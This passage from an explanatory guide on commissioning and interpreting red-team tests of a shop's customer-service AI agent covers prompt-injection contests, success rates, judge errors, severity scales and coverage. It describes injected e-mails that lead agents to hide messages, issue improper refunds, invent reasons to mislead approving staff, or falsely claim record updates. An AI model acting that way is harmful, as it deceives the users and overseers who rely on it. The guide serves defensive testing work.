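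The second contest also required attacks to be hidden from the user, because users tend to read an agent's final answer and not the log of its actions. In one scenario, a planted instruction told an e-mail assistant to mark a message about an important deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded more often against agents that used tools, like the shop's (4.8%), than against those that operated a computer screen (3.1%) or wrote code (2.5%).

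Those headline rates understate how often the agents did something harmful. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the attacker's action in about 16% of attempts, but its reply also met the required conditions in only about half of those cases. The 16% figure is more useful to an owner estimating potential losses, since an improper refund costs the same whether or not the agent hides it.

Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. CAISI helped with the analysis, and its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends such contests as a way for users to compare the risks of different models. A buyer can also use the result to choose a tester, because a collection of attacks that has beaten strong models is more valuable than a larger one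 that has beaten only weak models.

One participant wrote a family of nearly identical attacks that told the agent it was in a simulation. They worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. If that person had not entered, several models would have looked safer. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* examined 1,433 winning attacks from a contest the company ran with the University of California, Berkeley. Many did not depend on the type of agent. Falsely saying that a manager had approved a request could get an expense claim past one agent and make another order fifty times too much stock. The shop's testers should therefore include both tricks that have worked on quite different agents and frauds specific to refunds.

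Contestants in the study by Dziemian and colleagues could read the whole conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A stranger would lack these advantages, so the researchers regard their rates as an upper bound for a single exchange. Someone attacking the shop's agent would know less but could read its reply and write again, which the contest did not allow. The rates could therefore be too high or too low for the shop, which can find out only by testing its own agent.

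The models in both contests are now old. In a separate Gray Swan contest in November 2026, with different rules and scenarios, success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, so the differences between models remain large. Gray Swan appears not to have published the results of its $300,000 contest on indirect injection by early December. One of that contest's rules reflects how capable the targets have become. Kahn reports that a human participant must direct each agent, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores an agent that starts doing things it shouldn't.

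### One hostile e-mail and three barriers

Suppose a customer with one genuine order sends the shop a hostile e-mail, and the model follows every instruction in it. Three barriers remain. The payment software refuses any refund above $200, a staff member has to approve any refund above $100, and the order database releases only that customer's records. The table shows what would happen with each barrier alone and with all three.

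| What the e-mail demands | Refund cap only | Approval step only | Restricted database only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A $2,000 refund | Refused | Waits for staff | Paid | Refused |
| A $150 refund | Paid | Waits for staff | Paid | Waits for staff |
| An $80 refund | Paid | Paid | Paid | Paid |
| Another customer's address | Revealed | Revealed | Refused | Refused |

The $80 refund gets past every barrier. The shop can accept that loss, lower the approval threshold or limit the number of refunds per customer. It can decide before anyone attacks the model, because the table doesn't depend on how often the model fails.

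The table does depend on every barrier working, and an attack on the complete system tests a barrier only if it gets that far. If the model refuses all of the testers' e-mails, they have learned nothing about the refund cap. A working barrier can also hide a broken one. Imagine that a programmer forgot to set the cap, which the payment software should check after staff approval. The testers send 150 e-mails demanding $2,000, and the model follows 2% of them, so three requests reach the staff. If the staff catch each improper request 90% of the time, the chance that they catch all three is

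$$0.9^3 \approx 0.73.$$

The shop then has a 73% chance of getting a report that shows no money moved, even though only an employee's attention would stop an attacker from taking $2,000. The testers would have found the missing cap by sending a single request directly to the payment software.

Barriers can also fail together. If the model follows 2% of hostile e-mails and staff wrongly approve 10% of the resulting requests, multiplying the two rates gives one improper refund for every 500 e-mails. This holds only if the failures are unrelated. They won't be if the approval screen shows an explanation that the agent wrote, because the same e-mail can then make the agent request the refund and invent a good reason for it. The contestants who hid harmful actions from users showed that agents can be made to mislead the people who rely on them. If the invented reasons raised the rate of wrongful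 approvals to 60%, the shop would pay six times as many improper refunds.

To test the approval step, the firm can bypass the model and mix 20 improper requests into a normal day's work on the copy of the system. Half could come with a plausible explanation from the agent, and half with only the facts from the payment software. Comparing the two groups would show whether the explanations help or mislead staff, although 20 requests can reveal only a large difference. The staff should not know which requests are improper, but their manager should know about the test.

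The restricted database needs a different check, because it protects customers only if the system correctly identifies who is writing. Testers should find out where the customer's identity comes from. If the agent takes a name from the e-mail and passes it to the database, an attacker can claim to be another customer and get that person's records, even though the restriction is working as designed. Tests that use only honest names would miss this flaw. Senders can forge an e-mail address too, so the shop may need customers to log in before the agent discusses an order.

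After the separate tests, the firm should attack the whole system, because some attacks bypass every barrier. For example, a hijacked agent could write to a customer and promise a $2,000 refund. The payment software would receive no request, the staff would see nothing to approve, and the database would release no private data. But the customer would have the promise in writing, and Air Canada's experience with its chatbot suggests that the shop might have to honour it.

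## Reading success rates and severity

Suppose the security firm reports an attack success rate of 4% for the shop's agent, and the supplier of a rival agent advertises 1%. The rival may be less secure. The firm might have tried each attack ten times and counted it as a success if it worked at least once, or the supplier's judge might have missed most of the successes.

### What a success rate estimates

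In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (January 2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, all at Microsoft, ask when two such figures are comparable. They start with a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new drug survive for three years, against 40% on the usual treatment. Those figures matter because of what they suggest about future patients. The 65% is an *estimate* of the survival rate among everyone who might take the drug, and that wider rate is the *estimand*. Comparing three-year survival in one group with two-year survival in the other would mislead doctors, however many patients the trial had.

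An attack success rate is an estimate too. Comparing two of them makes sense only if their estimands are comparable and each test measures its own estimand validly. To define the estimand, Chouldechova and colleagues use what they call a *probabilistic threat model*, which has three parts:

- **Success criteria:** a precise rule for which responses count as a successful attack, applied as an infallible expert would apply it. For the shop, this could be any refund that its written policy doesn't allow.
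- **Goals:** what attackers want, and how common each aim is. Perhaps 70% of them want money and 30% want customers' addresses.
- **Conditions:** the attackers' resources, knowledge and limits, such as how many e-mails they can send.

Published rates often come without this information. The studies that Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed often defined the success rate ambiguously, and the published code often left out the calculation.

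Test prompts can also fail to match the goals. One widely used set of 160 "harmful" prompts includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of its ten prompts about political activities, only one asks for something that would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven are borderline, and two are plainly allowed. The set's creators reported success rates above 80% in this category for two OpenAI models, but those rates show little actual failure if most of the answers were acceptable. A tester would make the same mistake by counting refunds that the shop's policy permits as successful attacks.

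### One try or fifty

Published jailbreak rates usually count requests rather than attempts. The tester picks a request that the model should refuse, tries it one or more times, and records a success if any attempt works. More attempts make a success more likely, so testers can raise the rate without improving the attack.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that a well-known comparison of two jailbreak methods, with reported success rates of 89% and 31%, gave the methods different numbers of attempts. The first method collected 392 answers to each request and used the most promising one, while the second got one answer. If each answer has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 answers is 98%.

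They then repeated part of that study on two sizes of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. They sent each model 100 harmful requests under 49 settings and collected 49 answers per request under each setting, about 240,000 answers per model. The settings included *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token. About 20% of single answers were successes under all settings except some at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose with the temperature. A higher temperature reduced the chance of success for many requests and raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above zero. These changes cancel out in a single try, but a small chance per try adds up to a much larger one over 49 tries.

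In a second experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues ran the 160 prompts mentioned above on the smaller Llama 2 model. The original study had reported a 31% success rate with one answer per prompt and no jailbreak. When Chouldechova and colleagues asked for 50 answers per prompt at a high temperature, still with no jailbreak, the rate reached 83%. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original study had scored 88%, also with about 50 tries, and most of the others had stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, and the harmless prompts in the set inflate all of these figures. Still, some elaborate jailbreaks seem to have done no better than repeating the plain request. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and current models are much harder to break, but a success rate from 50 tries still isn't comparable with a rate from one.

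There is no general way to convert a single-try rate into a rate for repeated tries. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With *p* = 2% and *k* = 50, the chance that a target fails at least once is about 64%. But if 2% of the targets always fail and the rest never do, fifty tries per target find the same failures as one. The table shows both cases for 1,000 targets, where each target is one improper request about one made-up order.

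| | Targets broken with one try each | Targets broken with fifty tries each |
|---|---|---|
| Every target fails on 2% of tries | About 20 | About 636 |
| 20 targets always fail, 980 never do | 20 | 20 |

The two cases need different fixes. In the first, the shop should limit how many e-mails one person can send, because repeated attempts make success more likely. In the second, it should find out what the 20 orders have in common, such as payment by gift card. Real systems tend to fall between the two. In CAISI's tests of agents, for example, repeated attempts helped, but less than they would have if each attempt had been independent.

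A careful publisher therefore states the unit. Gray Swan's tracker labels its misuse figures as the chance of a break in one attempt. For chemical weapons, it gives 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be about 44% and 13%, respectively, but the label doesn't show whether they are. The tracker also gives Gemini 4 Neon 8.0% for *reward hacking*, where an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. That figure is a share of runs with no attacker involved, so it can't be compared with the 5.7%.

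### No successes in a hundred attempts

A result of zero is easy to overrate, especially in a test much smaller than FAR.AI's 1,000 random combinations. No successes in 100 independent attempts still allow, at 95% confidence, a true rate of about 3%, by the same calculation:

$$1-0.05^{1/100}\approx 0.03.$$

Dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer. If none of the shop's 150 automated attempts succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2%. At that rate, a thief who sent 1,000 such e-mails could expect about 20 refunds, or $4,000 at the $200 limit.

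The calculation applies only to attacks like the ones the testers tried, and not to someone who adapts to the defence.

### When the judge is wrong

The judge makes errors in both directions, and wrongly flagged failures can swamp the real successes. Suppose that the firm makes 10,000 attempts and 1% of them truly succeed. The judge, a language model, catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 3% of the failures. The reported rate is then

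$$0.90\times 0.01+0.03\times 0.99=0.0387,$$

or 3.9%, almost four times the true rate. Of the 387 flagged cases, only 90 are real, which is fewer than one in four.

If half of the attacks worked, the same judge would distort the result only slightly, giving a measured success rate of 46.5%. False alarms matter most for well-defended systems, because nearly all attacks on them fail and the judge can misclassify those failures as successes, so even an agent that resisted every attack would have a measured attack success rate of 3%.

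A person can read the 387 flagged cases and remove the false ones, which brings the rate down to 0.9%. Finding the ten successes that the judge missed would take far longer because they are among the 9,613 unflagged attempts. For refunds above the limit, the shop can avoid most of the problem by using the payment software's records, instead of the judge, to determine which attempts succeeded.

Real judges can be worse than this invented one. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares automated judges with the majority vote of human graders on 596 answers. A classifier trained for the task caught 97% of the successes, but about one in six of the answers it flagged were not successes. Three general-purpose language models generally raised fewer false alarms but caught only between 6% and 65% of the successes. Compared with the human graders, the classifier would have counted about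 17% more successes, and the least sensitive language model would have counted fewer than a tenth as many.

Some judge models refuse to process the harmful text they are supposed to grade. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reduces this problem by using a model without the usual restrictions. It also counts partly successful attacks as successes, though another tester could reasonably count them as failures.

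A comparison of two systems can be unfair even when the same judge scores both, because the judge may make different errors on each. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems both succeed half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The reported success rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures on the first system, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% on the second. In practice, two judges often marked one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, an error they rarely made with other models. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions. This removes many sources of unfairness, but the judge's error rates may still differ between models.

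Judge errors matter more when an attack is tried repeatedly, because testers commonly count it as successful if the judge flags any of the answers. With a 3% false-alarm rate, 50 harmless answers would produce at least one flag 78% of the time. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an attack that tries many random variations of a request ranked first among those compared, but last once the researchers corrected for the share of flags that were real. They recommend collecting several flagged answers per goal instead of stopping at the first.

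None of this matters much when testers only want to show that something is possible. If they get a $2,000 refund and the payment record confirms it, the shop needs to fix the problem whether it took five tries or five thousand.

### A rude reply and a stolen refund

Even an accurate success rate doesn't measure damage. If the firm sends the shop's agent 10,000 hostile e-mails, for example, the agent might reply rudely to 500 of them and pay an improper $200 refund on ten others. The combined success rate would be 5.1%, almost all of it rudeness that only the attacker sees. If the developer then trained the model to stay polite, the rate would fall about fiftyfold, to 0.1%, but the shop would still lose $2,000 in improper refunds.

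Attackers also have more reason to exploit the refund weakness. Few people will send a thousand e-mails to get a rude reply, but a thief who has received one refund will try again. The refund is therefore the more urgent finding, though a rude reply could also be damaging if a genuine customer received it and shared it widely. Severity schemes are meant to record such differences so that testers and owners don't have to argue about them from scratch.

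### Severity by consequence

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual scheme for ordinary software flaws, gives scores from 0 to 10. Intigriti, a bug-bounty company, considers it suitable for some AI findings. In its example, which is close to the shop's case, an injected instruction makes a support chatbot look up another customer's order without authorisation. CVSS can score this because it is a breach of confidentiality. Intigriti thinks CVSS does not fit harmful or biased output, where the damage is to people, a brand or the company's standing with regulators.

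Microsoft (2023) extended its existing severity ratings to AI instead of starting a separate list, because the ratings already covered many of the flaws an AI system can have. In the current version, Microsoft rates a prompt injection mainly by its consequences, but also by how easy it is to exploit.

| Finding | Treatment under Microsoft's scheme |
|---|---|
| An attacker obtains another user's data, or takes privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything | Critical |
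| The same, but the user has to click something first | Important |
| An attacker reconstructs confidential records from the training data | Important |
| Someone extracts the system's hidden instructions | Not a vulnerability |
| The system produces offensive text | In or out of scope for investigation, with no severity rating |

Under this scheme, the stolen addresses are critical and the rude reply gets no rating. Its entry on hidden instructions conflicts with OWASP's list, which counts their exposure among its ten risks. Anthropic agrees with Microsoft and publishes its own models' instructions. For the shop, the harm depends on whether the leaked instructions contain something sensitive, such as a password, or only something like a greeting.

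Microsoft's severity ratings for prompt injection depend on harm to another user, so they do not distinguish an $80 refund from a $2,000 one. The shop should add its own dollar thresholds.

### Severity by what a jailbreak unlocks

The draft scale that Anthropic published when Fable 5 returned has a different purpose. It measures how much a jailbreak would help someone carry out cyberattacks, on a scale from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Graders score four things and add up the results:

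- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have been serious. The same result today would score zero, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A severity rating therefore needs a date, because an old rating may now be too high.

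An improper refund gives nobody new hacking ability, so it would presumably score zero too. The scale is for developers and governments, and the Fable 5 shutdown that preceded it shows why they want one. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic then closed it to everyone. Anthropic called the alleged jailbreak narrow, while officials relied on a report from a partner they considered highly credible. Without an agreed scale, the company and the officials had no common way to settle how serious it was.

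Anthropic has an interest in a scale that gives narrow jailbreaks low scores, but one of its own rules works against that interest. Graders can't lower the calculated score, but they can raise it, for instance if a narrow technique produces one very dangerous result. CNAS wants the government to assess severity itself. Three of its four criteria resemble Anthropic's. The fourth, depth, is whether the jailbreak works only for a single reply or also through a long conversation or an agent's extended work. This is a sensible addition, since a real attack takes many steps.

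Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, proposed a CVSS-style rating in November. Until developers adopt a common scale, one company may rate a finding "high severity" that another would consider minor.

### Whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability

Companies disagree about whether jailbreaks belong in these schemes. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude them from their programmes for reporting security flaws, according to AI Frontiers. Google's reason is that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, so it prefers that users report bad answers inside the product. Another argument for exclusion is that a security flaw usually gives someone access to data or powers that belong to others, whereas a person who jailbreaks a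 chatbot may only get text on their own screen. Microsoft's bounty rules made a similar distinction in 2024, when prompt injections that affected only the attacker typically earned nothing.

Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave, who wrote the AI Frontiers article, reject Google's reason, pointing out that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They also object to the consequences of exclusion. Barton-Cooper e-mailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Researchers who report a jailbreak may also lack the legal protection that companies offer to people who report ordinary flaws. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that AI developers can learn from security specialists' two decades of scoring software flaws.

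The boundary argument is convincing when a jailbreak produces a rude poem, but much weaker when it produces help with a weapon, because the victims are outside the system and the attacker only needs to read the output. Developers of very capable models therefore have good reason to accept reports of jailbreaks and rate their severity, whatever term they use for them.

The disagreement extends to prompt injection. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes an attack that the company reported to Microsoft in August 2025. Microsoft replied that it was not a security issue because an existing feature that lets users mark the projects they trust should prevent the attack. A buyer can run into the same problem by asking only for "vulnerabilities" in the contract. The buyer should ask for every case in which the agent broke one of its written rules, and let the testers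 label the cases afterwards.

### What the report has to include

The shop can use a success rate only if the report also contains the facts below. The examples describe one invented finding.

| Fact | Example |
|---|---|
| What counted as a success | A reply contained another test customer's address |
| Who the testers imitated, and their instructions | A stranger with an e-mail account; instructions reprinted in full |
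| Where the attacks came from | 20 e-mails from a public collection, and ten that the testers adapted to this agent |
| Counts, in a stated unit | 4 of 150 attempts; 3 of 30 e-mails worked at least once in five tries |
| What was under test | Model version, temperature, filter switched on, dates of the test |
| The judge and its errors | A program searched for the addresses; a person read every flagged reply and 50 others, and found no mistakes |
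| Consequence | Any stranger can obtain a customer's address without anyone clicking; critical on Microsoft's scale |

The success rate in this example is 2.7% per attempt or 10% per e-mail, and a report that gave only one of these figures would be accurate but hard to compare with other results. The shop should also ask for a log of every attempt, including the failures, so that it can calculate next year's rate in the same way as this year's, even if it hires a different firm. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the logs from earlier studies were not detailed enough to recalculate the rates.

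## Judging how much a test covered

A success rate describes only the attacks the testers tried. If the firm also reports that it covered 60% of the ways to attack the shop's agent, the shop needs to know what would have counted as 100%. Nobody can list every possible attack, so any such percentage has to be measured against something that can be listed, usually the entries on a public threat list, the parts of the system, or the losses its owner fears.

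A threat list is the easiest measure of coverage to use, and it makes reports comparable. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, scores an attacking program's coverage by how many of six threat categories it activates. A program could score six out of six with very little testing in each category. These categories, like OWASP's list and ATLAS, also leave out the shop's refund rules.

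Counting the parts of the system that were tested exposes different gaps, such as a mailbox or a tool that nobody attacked. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of this kind, built from ten open-source agent applications. Each of its 46 scenarios combines an attacker's goal with a place where the attacker can insert text. In one, the attacker uses a product review to try to make a buyer's agent e-mail them customer data. In another, the attacker uses an invoice or a note to try to make a merchant's agent issue an unauthorised refund. But a plain count of parts gives an attack route that reaches the payment software the same weight as one that leads to a rude reply.

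The owner cares most about losses. *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems* (Moulton, O'Brien and Hastings, 2025) converts the results of automated attacks into estimates of financial loss, which lets an owner compare defences in financial terms. But somebody has to think of each loss first, and CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* points out that an automated tool cannot do that. Majumdar and colleagues want management, legal and risk staff to take part in red-teaming, and identifying possible losses is a good job for them. The shop's bookkeeper, for example, may know of a refund fraud that no security tester has seen.

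The shop can combine the last two in a table, with a row for each place where text enters the system and a column for each loss. A public threat list can then help the shop notice a missing row or column.

### A coverage table for the shop's agent

This invented table has six entry points and five harmful outcomes. "Fixed" and "adaptive" describe the strongest kind of attack the testers tried in each cell.

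| Where the text enters | Improper refund | Another customer's data | Scam e-mail in the shop's name | False promise to a customer | Runaway computing costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of a customer's e-mail | Adaptive | Adaptive | Adaptive | Adaptive | Fixed |
| Attached pictures and files | Adaptive | Adaptive | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Product reviews | Ruled out | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
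| Courier's tracking page | Ruled out | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Help documents | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried |
| Agent's notes from earlier sessions | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried |

The testers tried 18 of the 30 cells (60%) but made adaptive attacks in only six (20%). In the other 12, the shop has learned only how the agent handles fixed attacks, the weaker kind of test. The 60% figure therefore doesn't show that the test dealt with more than half of the risk, though a manager who sees only that figure will probably conclude that it did.

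The untested cells also follow a pattern, because the contract excluded tampering with the help documents and nobody tried to plant anything in the agent's notes. A false rule in those notes could affect every later customer, so the shop might decide that half of its possible losses lie in the row for the notes. In that case, the testers covered 60% of the cells but less than half of the possible losses.

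Each tried cell, like each entry on a threat list, also needs its number of attempts, and it helps to record how far the attacks got. In one of GreyZone's banking tests, a planted note made the assistant choose the attacker as the payee and then ask the user to confirm. The test ended there without a payment, so Zhou and colleagues correctly counted the attack as a failure. An owner would still want to know that the only remaining safeguard was the user noticing the wrong payee.

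### Cells that cannot occur

Two cells are labelled "ruled out" because the shop's software withholds the refund tool while the agent answers questions about products or deliveries. Leaving them out of the denominator raises coverage from 60% to 64% (18 of 28). Because the label raises the coverage figure, the report should support each use of it with a reason, a direct test and a date. Here, a tester would ask the agent a delivery question, send a refund request from the agent's session and confirm that the software rejects it.

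Even then the label may be wrong. If the agent can copy text from a review into its notes, a planted instruction can stay there until a later task in which the refund tool is available. Nobody has tested the row that the two ruled-out cells depend on, so the shop should count both cells as "not tried" for now.

### Estimating what two teams missed

A coverage table shows where the testers looked but not how many flaws they missed there. Biologists estimate the number of frogs in a pond by catching some, marking and releasing them, then catching a second batch and seeing how many have marks. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, suggests estimating the number of unknown software flaws in the same way, by commissioning three or more independent penetration tests of one target.

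Two teams are enough to show the calculation. Suppose that team A finds 12 flaws in the shop's agent, team B finds 10, and six flaws are on both lists. Team A found six of team B's ten, or 60%. If it found 60% of all the flaws, its 12 flaws imply a total of

$$N \approx \frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20.$$

Together the teams found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws, so about four remain. Geer recommends a correction for small samples, which gives an estimated total of (13 × 11)/7 − 1, or about 19. The estimate is rough with numbers this small, and a standard approximation puts the upper end of the 95% range at about 25.

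The method assumes that the teams work independently, that every flaw is equally easy to find, and that the system doesn't change between the tests. In practice, some flaws are much easier to find than others. Both teams will find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If both teams only send e-mails, flaws that an attacker can reach only through the help documents will appear on neither list. The formula would still give 20 if that row had 15 more flaws. If the teams divide the entry points between them, they will have few findings in common however thorough they are, and the estimate will be too high.

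GreyZone's results show how the formula can mislead when testers are similar. Zhou and colleagues ran four automated attack tools three times on each of the 46 scenarios. Two of the tools, PyRIT and Dreadnode, each broke 15 scenarios, including 13 that both broke. The formula therefore estimates that 15 × 15/13, or about 17.3, scenarios can be broken in total. The two tools had already broken 17, so almost none seemed to be left, but a third tool, Promptfoo, broke an eighteenth. The tools were similar in that all four used GPT models to write their attacks and each could plant text only once per run. All four broke 12 of the 18 scenarios that any of them broke. They all failed in the other 28, and nobody knows how many of those a better attacker could break.

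Software engineers have studied the problem for decades. Geer describes a 1993 paper on software design reviews, in which Vander Wiel and Votta simulated what happens when the assumptions fail. They advised grouping flaws by how easy they are to find and making a separate estimate for each group. That is sound advice for a large project, but 16 flaws are too few to divide into groups.

Nobody appears to have published such an estimate for red-team findings about an AI system. Two related estimates come closest. VSAT, a preprint cited in Theodoro's *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026), estimates how complete a language model's security audit of web applications is, so the AI is the auditor rather than the system being tested. Theodoro's own experiments estimate how many of an agent's actions are missing from every log. In a live trial, the 95% range contained the true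 number in 269 of 277 usable runs, out of 300 planned. That result depended on combining two message logs with a different kind of record, which showed the system's final state. With the message logs alone, the range contained the true number in only 10 of the same 277 runs. In simulations, the estimate also failed without any sign of the problem in its output.

A second team should therefore work differently from the first. While one team sends hostile e-mails, the other could read the code and permission settings. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compared security reviews by language models with a conventional code scanner. One model, Claude Opus 4.6, found all the command-injection flaws that the scanner reported, but only 8% of the scanner's findings about resource limits. Running the same model again is a poor substitute for a second team. According to Snyk (2026), which sells the scanner,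 80 of the 161 findings that Claude reported beyond the scanner's list appeared in only one of five identical runs. Some of those are probably false alarms, which would push the estimate up because they rarely turn up twice.

The teams also have to agree on what counts as the same flaw. Two reports of the agent revealing an address may have the same cause or different causes. In one of Theodoro's simulated settings, matching records by their effect instead of by an exact identifier cut the share of correct ranges from about 95% to 40%.

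The shop could do a cheap version of this by having two of the firm's testers work separately from the same brief for the first three days. If they find mostly different flaws, many more probably remain. If their lists are nearly identical, that is only weak evidence that few remain, because the testers may think alike.

### Planting known faults

Another check is to put known faults into the system and count how many the testers find. Programmers call this *mutation testing* when they apply it to automated tests. *Test vs Mutant* (2026) describes the classical method, in which developers make small changes to a program, run the tests on each altered copy, and calculate the share of changes that make a test fail. Meta uses a version of this in its own products. Foster, Harper and colleagues report in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) that the company's system created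 9,095 faults aimed at particular concerns, such as privacy, and wrote 571 new tests to catch faults that existing tests had missed.

Researchers have applied this check to AI agents. *AgentAssay* (2026) plants changes in an agent's prompt, tools, model or context. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) used 14 kinds of change to create 1,084 altered versions of ten multi-agent workflows. The standard sets of tests were worst at detecting silently removed restrictions, catching only 19% to 28% of them. That is worrying for the shop, whose safety depends mostly on restrictions. An agent that has lost a restriction still does its ordinary work correctly, so it will pass a test of that work.

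Both works grade automated tests, but a buyer could grade human testers the same way, though published examples of this for AI systems seem to be lacking. The shop might plant ten faults in its test copy, such as a missing daily refund total, a filter that skips attachments, and a mailbox key that still works after cancellation. Suppose the firm finds seven of the ten, along with 14 real flaws. If the real flaws are about as hard to find as the planted ones, the 14 are about 70% of all the real flaws, so the total is about 20 and the firm missed about six. Ten planted faults give only a rough estimate. Finding seven of them is consistent with a true detection rate from 35% to 93%, and so with a total of 15 to 40 real flaws.

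The planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones, because whoever plants them has to think of them first. Some planted changes aren't faults. For example, replacing a word in the agent's instructions with a synonym may make no difference, so missing it shouldn't lower the testers' score.

The contract should say that the shop may plant faults, and whoever answers the emergency telephone needs a list of them. The faults belong in a separate copy of the system, used for only part of the test, because a planted fault such as a missing refund limit could hide a real flaw. Someone then has to delete that copy so that its settings never reach customers. The shop can test its own staff in a similar way. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends "fire drills" in which someone triggers a harmless incident and measures how long it takes to contain.

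### When a result goes out of date

A test covers the system as it was when it was tested. If the shop later gives the agent a tool for issuing gift cards, the coverage table gains a column of six untested cells, and coverage falls from 18 of 30 cells (60%) to 18 of 36 (50%).

Different changes make different results obsolete.

| Change | Results that lapse | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| A new model or model version | Every result that depended on the model's reactions | All saved attacks, a sample of honest e-mails, and new adaptive attacks in the costliest cells |
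| New wording in the agent's instructions | The same results, though the effect may be small | Saved attacks and honest e-mails |
| A new tool | "Ruled out" labels that relied on its absence | Direct requests to the tool, then attacks that try to misuse it |
| A new source of text | "Ruled out" labels that relied on a closed route | Harmless planted instructions, then attacks for every outcome |
| A wider permission | Tests of the old limit | Direct requests just beyond the new limit |

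Another advantage of controls outside the model is that their test results stay valid for longer. The direct test of the refund limit, for example, is still valid after the model changes.

Since the supplier may replace the model, the shop should ask for a fixed version or advance warning. Attackers also improve, even if the system stays the same. A small company could reasonably treat every result about the model's behaviour as expired after a year, or earlier if one of the listed changes happens.

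### Repairs that block an attack and repairs that remove its cause

Suppose the agent revealed a customer's address to a stranger who e-mailed it posing as that customer. The shop could add the wording of the stranger's e-mail to its filter, which would block that e-mail and others with similar wording. Or it could make customers log in and have the database check their identity, which would stop this leak however the stranger worded the request.

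Prompt injection itself has no repair of the second kind yet. Sinha and colleagues compare such weaknesses to two older ones in ordinary computing: Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, and the insecure protocol that networks use to direct internet traffic. Engineers couldn't remove either, so they block known attacks, make new ones harder to carry out and add layers of defence. The shop can do the same, but the report should distinguish "this e-mail no longer works" from "the agent can no longer cause this loss".

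A retest should begin by repeating the original attack enough times to distinguish a repaired system from an unrepaired one. If the attack used to work on 2% of tries, an unrepaired system would still produce 20 failed attempts in a row 67% of the time. About 150 failed attempts in a row would be reasonable evidence that the repair worked. Somebody who didn't write the repair should then try variations of the attack and other routes to the same loss. A repair to the model or a filter also needs the usual check with honest e-mails.

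*Reality Check* (2025) recommends periodic red-teaming to find out whether updates have introduced new weaknesses or undone earlier fixes.

### What repeated automated tests add

The shop already plans to rerun the firm's attacks after every change. Bousetouane (2026), in *Human-on-the-Bridge*, criticises red-teaming for often happening in isolated rounds and proposes that experts write reusable traps and scoring rules, which software then applies to each new version. In trials with 23,500 agent turns, this approach found agents that claimed to have updated a record but had not used the tool that updates it. This failure was visible in the log of tool calls but not in the agents' replies. Bousetouane works for the company that makes the testing software, so the trials are better evidence that such failures exist than that this product is the best way to find them.

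Repeating a test can be cheap. Zhou and colleagues estimate, from the computing that PyRIT used in GreyZone, that a run with a small model costs at most about two cents. At that rate, twenty runs in each of the shop's 18 tried cells would cost about $7, plus the cost of running the agent. A stronger attacking model would cost more.

A year of passed tests shows that the old attacks still fail. These results keep the "fixed" cells in the coverage table up to date, but they don't make those cells "adaptive" or add anything to the cells that nobody tested. CSET considers automation useful when an exercise has clear boundaries, and notes that each tool handles only certain kinds of input.

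### What a report should disclose

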